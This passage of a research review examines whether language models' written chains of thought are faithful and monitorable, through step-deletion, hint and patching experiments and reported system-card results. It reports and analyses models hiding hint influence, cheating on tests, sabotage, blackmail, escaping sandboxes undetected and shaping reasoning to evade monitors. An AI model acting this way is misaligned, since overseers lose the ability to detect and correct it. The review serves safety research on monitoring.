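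A follow-up by Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, covered 25 tasks. Adjusting one internal state before Llama began to answer raised its average accuracy from 46% to 85%, with only about 19 tokens written per question. Written reasoning reached 69%. However, Mehrafarin and Konstas calculated each question's adjustment from patches they had already sorted by whether each patch produced the right answer. Using an average adjustment for the whole task left accuracy at 46%. The experiment shows that the model can reach the right answer with much less text, but finding the adjustment required knowing that answer.

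### Concepts shared by direct and reasoned answers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, asked whether a model uses the same internal concepts with and without written reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features that each ideally represent one concept. They recorded which features were active at the answer in both conditions, for five models and four sets of questions. They then removed the shared features from the run without written reasoning and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

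Removing the shared features lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect. The effect was usually largest in the middle to late layers. The degree of overlap poorly predicted the size of the effect, since an above-median overlap made an above-median effect only 8% more likely than usual. Some features with large effects represented concepts that never appeared in the written reasoning.

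Wang and colleagues interpret a large drop as evidence of faithful reasoning. But the prompt contains the question in both conditions, so the question alone could activate the shared features. Like Tutek and colleagues, they used only cases where the direct and reasoned answers agreed. To show that the written steps contribute, they would have to change a step and check whether the features at the answer also change.

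### Which claims need internal evidence

Editing the text is the most direct way to test some claims. For example, a teacher who corrects a model's marking checklist wants to know whether the grade will follow the correction, and Somov and colleagues' experiment measures whether it does. Editing the text is also the most direct test of claims that certain steps are sufficient for the answer, or that deleting them would change it. Patching tests these claims less directly because people who use the model won't be changing one layer at a time.

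| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The answer changes if someone edits or deletes the step | Text experiments |
| These steps are enough for the answer, or can replace one another | Text experiments on sets of steps |
| The answer depends on knowledge that the step states, even if nobody writes it down | Unlearning or another internal intervention |
| The activations at the step encode what its words say, and the model uses that content | Patching with a predicted answer |
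| The model used this step while a backup was available | Internal tests that keep the backup from responding |

The last claim is the hardest to test. Suppose a model has written all four facts about the theatre, and an experimenter wants to know whether it used the rows and seats, the stalls and balcony, or both. The experimenter could corrupt the activations that carry the rows and seats to the answer and keep all other activations as they were in the original run. If the model hadn't used the stalls and balcony in that run, it then can't switch to them as a backup, so the answer changes. If it had used both pairs, the stalls and balcony still support the answer. Halpern's revised definition of a cause handles backups in the same way. A text experiment can keep the wording of the other steps fixed, but it can't stop the model from processing them differently.

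Models do contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda describe components that take over when an experimenter disables others, and cite a study in which these components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds such components by removing the main ones first, then testing which of the rest have become important. Applying either method to a chain of thought requires knowing which activations carry each step. That is feasible for an invented name at a known position, but much harder for a plan that influences hundreds of later tokens.

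## What step tests show about faithfulness and monitoring

People who oversee a model rarely need to know which layer carried a step. They want to know whether they can rely on what the model wrote, which involves three separate claims:

- The answer depends on the written steps.
- The steps mention every important influence on the answer.
- An overseer can predict the model's behaviour from the steps.

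Each claim can hold without the other two. Suppose a model screens job applicants, and a candidate's name makes the model more likely to mention a gap in their experience. It then rejects the candidate because of the gap. The decision depends on the written step, but the text doesn't mention the name, and an overseer couldn't predict that the same résumé would succeed under a different name. Now suppose a model decides before it writes anything, then writes a complete and accurate account of its reasons in French for a monitor that can't read French. Finally, a model might write "let's hack" before it cheats on a test. It would have cheated without writing that, and the phrase doesn't explain why it cheats, but a monitor can use it to predict the cheating.

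| Example | Answer depends on the steps | Steps mention every influence | Overseer can predict behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé with an unmentioned bias | Yes | No | No |
| Full account in French, written afterwards | No | Yes | No |
| "Let's hack" | No | No | Yes |

Li, Ma and colleagues studied two real cases in which evidence for one claim did not support another. In the first, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. Removing an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random signals changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the verdict depends on the content of the reasoning. But a jury of three OpenAI models could not reliably grade that reasoning, even when given the reference answer. Its grades matched the human ones 42% of the time, while grading everything "correct" would have matched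 53%. Judging a technical argument is harder than noticing a stated intention to cheat, so this result is only weak evidence about monitors that look for bad intentions.

In the second case, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority, although seven analyses of the model's internals found no compact mechanism behind the change. But a rule that used only the final answer did just as well, so the reasoning may not have helped the monitor.

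### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Most experiments on the second claim put a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts their history. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added features such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that models' answers shifted but their explanations didn't mention the feature. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. By Young's account, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chen's team also trained a model with reinforcement learning, which led it to exploit hints more often, but it still mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

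Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and varied more by model family and training method than by size. Models acknowledged 53.9% of hints that appealed to a user's opinion, but 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer.

These rates are less precise than they look, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 chains gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. It is also hard to tell which answers a hint changed, because the 41,832 runs work out at exactly one for each combination of model, question and condition. When two options are about equally likely, almost any extra words in the prompt could change the model's answer. Some answers probably changed for reasons unrelated to what the hint said, and in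 those cases a chain that doesn't mention the hint has left nothing out.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their visible answers. Young infers that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. But answers may also omit the hint because they are usually much shorter than the reasoning. Either way, a monitor that reads only the answer will miss many influences that appear in the reasoning.

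### Removing the hint and keeping the reasoning

If the reasoning doesn't mention a hint, the hint might have influenced the answer directly, or it might still have changed what the model wrote in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues tested this by moving reasoning from a prompt with a hint to a prompt without one. They took their hints from *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025). A typical hint was "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong.

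DeepSeek-R1-Distill Qwen-14B answered each MMLU question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. Macar and colleagues kept 40 questions where the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by more than ten percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then cut the chain after each sentence, added each partial chain to the question without the hint, and had the model continue it 100 times.

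The more of the chain Macar and colleagues transplanted, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence causing most of it. So the written reasoning can lead a model to the hinted answer even when the hint is gone. They call this "nudged reasoning". In their account, the hint slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across all their chains, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

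Hints leave the answer unchanged more than 80% of the time, which suggests that the model is still working through the question rather than settling on the hinted answer and then making up a justification.

However, part of the result follows from the choice of chains. Suppose a model without a hint answers B on 20% of runs. If an experimenter picks a run that ends in B and resamples from each sentence in it, the share of B will on average climb from 20% towards 100%, simply because the chosen run ends in B. The climb therefore doesn't show that the hint caused the bias. A useful control would be to resample unhinted chains that reached the same wrong answer.

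A better control would transplant randomly chosen hinted chains, whatever their answer. Suppose the hint raises the share of B from 20% to 50%, and random hinted chains still produce B 45% of the time after the hint is removed. Then 25 of the 30 percentage points the hint added pass through the text of the chains. The difference in the use of "Wait" is better evidence that the hint changes the reasoning than the climb is, because it comes from all the chains, not just those that ended in the hinted answer.

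### Many small influences

Many cumulative steps would produce a gradual climb in the probability of the hinted answer, whereas linked steps would produce a jump at the last step and redundant steps a jump at the first. Resampling also rules out a simpler explanation, in which one biased sentence near the start leads the model to all the rest. If that were true, the unhinted model would have continued from that sentence to the hinted answer on its own, and the probability would have risen immediately.

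An invented example shows why deletion would miss such a bias. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving the hinted answer, and a chain contains 20 slightly biased sentences that each add 0.2 to the log-odds of that answer.

| Biased sentences in place | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 86% |
| 19 | 83% |
| 10 | 45% |
| None | 10% |

Deleting one sentence lowers the probability by less than three percentage points, and an experimenter would need about 1,500 runs in each condition for that drop to be twice its standard error. Anyone who tested one sentence at a time with 100 runs would probably conclude that none of the 20 sentences had an effect, although together they raise the probability from 10% to 86%.

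A monitor also has difficulty detecting a model's bias, because every sentence in its reasoning may be true and relevant, and the bias may lie only in which facts the model included. Macar and colleagues warn that it may be hard to find a single lie in such a chain.

### Bias across many résumés

An overseer may still find the bias by comparing many chains. Macar and colleagues compared chains from Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They used eight prompts on which its decisions varied, and changed only the candidate's name to suggest a Black or white man or woman. For each résumé and name, they generated 500 chains and resampled once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and measured how much each group changed the chance of an interview.

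Sentences that called the candidate overqualified had some of the strongest negative effects. Mentioning skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often hurt the candidate too. The chains almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender, but sentences that favoured an interview were somewhat more common for one group of candidates than for another. Between Black women and white men, the difference in how often a type of sentence appeared correlated at 0.25 with that type's effect on the decision.

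They estimate that the sentences account for 77.5% of the effect of the name on average, and the result is significant for five of the eight résumés. This estimate comes from a regression on which sentences appeared, without any intervention, so it could be too high. They acknowledge that a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" predicts the decision almost perfectly without causing it. A regression that included such sentences would make them appear to transmit the whole effect of the name.

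Still, the experiment shows that a large set of chains can be informative even when no single chain is. A remark about overqualification would seem plausible to an employer reading one rejection, but an auditor with thousands of chains could see that the model makes this remark more often about some candidates than others.

### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

Korbak and colleagues accept that written reasoning is incomplete but still argue for monitoring it. They give two reasons why it may reveal misbehaviour. The first is necessity, since some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate results. If the most dangerous tasks are among them, a model can't do them without leaving some relevant text. The second is propensity, meaning that models often write down what they are doing even when they don't need to. Propensity is less dependable because a change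 in training could remove it.

Monitors have already caught models writing in their reasoning that they would sabotage a task, or that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website. Reading the reasoning has also helped researchers find faults in their own tests, for example when a model wrote that it was being evaluated.

Korbak and colleagues point out gaps in the argument from necessity. A hard task guarantees that some of the reasoning appears in the text, but the incriminating part may be easy enough for the model to do internally. Some harmful actions may need little reasoning at all. Reasoning that looks harmless is weak evidence of safety if the model could have planned the harm without writing it down.

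They also warn that developers could damage monitorability by training on the reasoning itself. Google has since measured this in a small training run, according to a passage from its Gemini 4 Argon safety card quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The model learned to exploit flaws in its tasks, and the share of exploits that its reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. In a comparable run where training did not act on the reasoning, mentions of exploits stayed roughly constant. A step test might not detect this kind of change, because the model could depend just as heavily on the reasoning that remains.

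### Does the answer come before the reasoning?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* that models often settle on an answer internally and then keep writing as if they were still deliberating. They tested nine open models on seven sets of problems. After each step, they estimated whether the model had committed to the correct answer by using a "logit lens", which converts a model's internal values into probabilities for the next token. They counted a probability above 30% as commitment and compared this with whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet.

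The two matched on 61.9% of steps on average. Of the mismatches their detectors flagged, 58.0% were "confabulated steps", in which the internal estimate barely changed. They interpret most of these as text written after the model had settled on an answer.

The measure doesn't fully support that interpretation, because it counts a mismatch both when the model commits to an answer before the text states it and when the text states the answer but the internal estimate stays low. An estimate that barely moves is consistent with either case. The paper reports that 85% of confabulated steps occurred without premature convergence, which it defines as committing at least two steps before the text states the answer, so it is hard to see how so many could be cases of early commitment. The test for whether the text has reached the answer also searches for the correct answer's wording, so a model could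 pass it by restating the options before deciding on one.

Their interventions give more direct evidence. Replacing the text of confabulated steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. This suggests that the confabulated steps had little effect, although the result would look the same if other steps repeated their content. They also cut chains short, and accuracy was 7.8 points higher when the cut fell at a confabulated step than at a random one. But if confabulated steps tend to come late, cutting there leaves the model with more of its reasoning, which could explain the difference.

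They also found that reasoning improved accuracy most on tasks where the timing matched least. The correlation was −0.42, but it depended heavily on one set of planning problems, and a rank correlation was not significant.

If models often commit to an answer early, that weakens the claim that the answer depends on the later text, but the text can still be useful to a monitor. For example, a model might decide to cheat at step 2 and write "I'll hard-code the expected outputs" at step 9. The sentence is late but accurate, and a monitor that reads it before the model acts can still prevent the harm. Late text is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know *why* the model decided to cheat, because the model may be justifying a decision it has already made.

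### Measuring what monitors catch

The most direct way to test the third claim is to give a monitor the reasoning and count how often it is right. Many developers use a set of tests that Guan and colleagues released. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three types:

- **Intervention tests** change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change influenced the model.
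- **Process tests** ask whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve the task.
- **Outcome tests** ask whether the monitor can predict a property of the final response without seeing it.

The usual score is g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it as the share of positive cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases that it doesn't flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

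Intervention tests need many runs, because a monitor can only be tested on prompts where the intervention has an effect, and finding those prompts takes repeated sampling. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling 30 responses to each prompt with the intervention and 30 without it. Some of these responses are used to find the prompts on which the intervention works, and the rest are used to score the monitor. Using the same responses for both would favour prompts where the effect looked large by chance.

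MonitorBench, another set of tests, corrects for answers that the model would have given anyway. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) sets out its score:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{hint, hinted answer})}{R},\ 1\right)$$

Here $R$ is the minimum share of the hinted answers that the hint caused. If a hint raises B's share of answers from 20% to 50%, at least 30 of every 50 B answers are due to the hint, so $R$ is 0.6. A monitor that attributes 45% of the B answers to the hint then scores 0.75. Scoring this way solves the problem with Young's single runs, but a monitor that flags every chain gets the maximum score. In MonitorBench, monitors also did worse when a hint mainly affected the final response than when a condition in the prompt shaped the intermediate reasoning, according to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026).

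### Recent models are harder to monitor

OpenAI's tests on its latest generation of models found that Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Passages of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) quoted in the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* describe monitors that are given only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or both. OpenAI uses monitors given both in practice, and says that further declines of this size would significantly reduce its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

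OpenAI also measures controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should look like. High controllability is a warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide things in it. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% and 1.7% for two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking. Six months earlier, OpenAI had published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

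In November, OpenAI combined controllability with a second proxy, how well a model performs without writing any reasoning, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The second proxy corresponds to $v(\text{none})$, the result for the bare question in the step tests. When $v(\text{none})$ is already high, all the steps in a chain may be inert.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the same ability by how long the problems would take a person. Without written steps, Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. In the system card, AISI warns that its estimate for Astra may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

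In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's report on these tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They also tested a monitor that saw only actions. In the weakest of their simulated sandboxes, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions. The result shows that watching actions is not yet a full substitute for reading the reasoning, but it doesn't show how many of the missed escapes the reasoning would have revealed.

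### What the structure of the steps adds

None of these evaluations records whether the steps are linked, redundant or cumulative. The following inferences about why that matters are this report's own.

The structure of the reasoning matters most to an overseer who wants to change the answer by correcting the text. If a model multiplies 18 rows by 30 seats and the theatre really has 17 rows, correcting that step should change the answer from 540 to 510. If the model took 540 from two guidebooks that are both wrong, correcting one may not change the answer, because the other still gives 540. If the answer depends on many slightly biased steps, each correction helps a little. In all three cases, the relevant tests are those that edit the text, even though they gave higher scores than internal patches in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment.

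For an overseer who only wants to detect a problem, the difficulties are partly reversed:

| Steps | To change the answer by correcting the text | To detect the problem by reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Linked | Correct any one of them | Read them together |
| Redundant | Correct all of them | Notice any one of them |
| Cumulative | Correct enough of them | Compare many steps or many chains |
| Inert | Corrections have no effect | The step may still reveal the problem |

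Linked steps can each look harmless. For example, "the test file lists the expected outputs" and "my function is allowed to read that folder" are ordinary remarks about a programming task, but together they describe a way to cheat. A monitor that scores one sentence at a time could miss this. Redundant steps make detection easier, because a model that writes three separate reasons to cheat gives the monitor three chances to detect it.

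A step that has no effect on what a model does can still help a monitor predict it. Suppose a model writes "let's hack" in 60% of the runs in which it cheats and 5% of the runs in which it doesn't. Deleting the sentence never changes what the model does, but a monitor that flags it would have a g-mean² of 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. Similarly, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation do little to cause blackmail, but those sentences might help predict it. Testing this would require comparing how often they appear in runs with and without blackmail.

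### When a low dependence score should lower trust

Korbak and colleagues suggest testing whether changes to the reasoning affect the output, and say that if the output rarely changes, the reasoning could be performative. Whether this result should also reduce trust in a monitor depends on why people trust it.

If monitoring relies on the model needing to write out its reasoning, a low score can be serious. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. When the model has to write out its plan, the monitor catches 95% of bad runs, so a run that passes has about a 0.05% chance of being bad. If the model can misbehave without writing out its plan and the monitor catches only 40%, that chance rises to about 0.6%, roughly twelve times higher. The absence of an alarm is then much less reassuring, although an alarm still always indicates misbehavior.

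A low score from deleting single steps doesn't show that a model can do without written reasoning, because redundant steps also score low. High performance from the question alone is much better evidence that the reasoning is unnecessary. The test should also use tasks that resemble the harmful ones, since a model that can classify film reviews without written reasoning may still need it to plan a cyberattack.

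A low score on a step test matters less when a monitor is trusted because of its measured success rate. If the monitor caught 95% of known cheating in realistic tests, that figure still holds even if the model's answers didn't depend on the incriminating sentences. But finding that they didn't is a reason to repeat the monitor's tests after each round of training, because a model that doesn't need those sentences could stop writing them and cheat just as well.

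A high score doesn't guarantee that monitoring will work either. In the hint-transplant experiment, the text was enough to lead the model to the hinted answer, but readers still couldn't find the hint in it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. One is that the model needs written reasoning for complex tasks. A step test can help check that condition, but monitoring still fails if any of the others doesn't hold.

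Dependence and monitorability can still improve together. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training method that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output, without using a monitor in training. Monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer. A step can carry information about the output without causing it, so the extra dependence may be a side effect of the training and not the reason that monitors improved. Deleting the newly informative steps and asking for the answer again would show how many of them the answer depends on.
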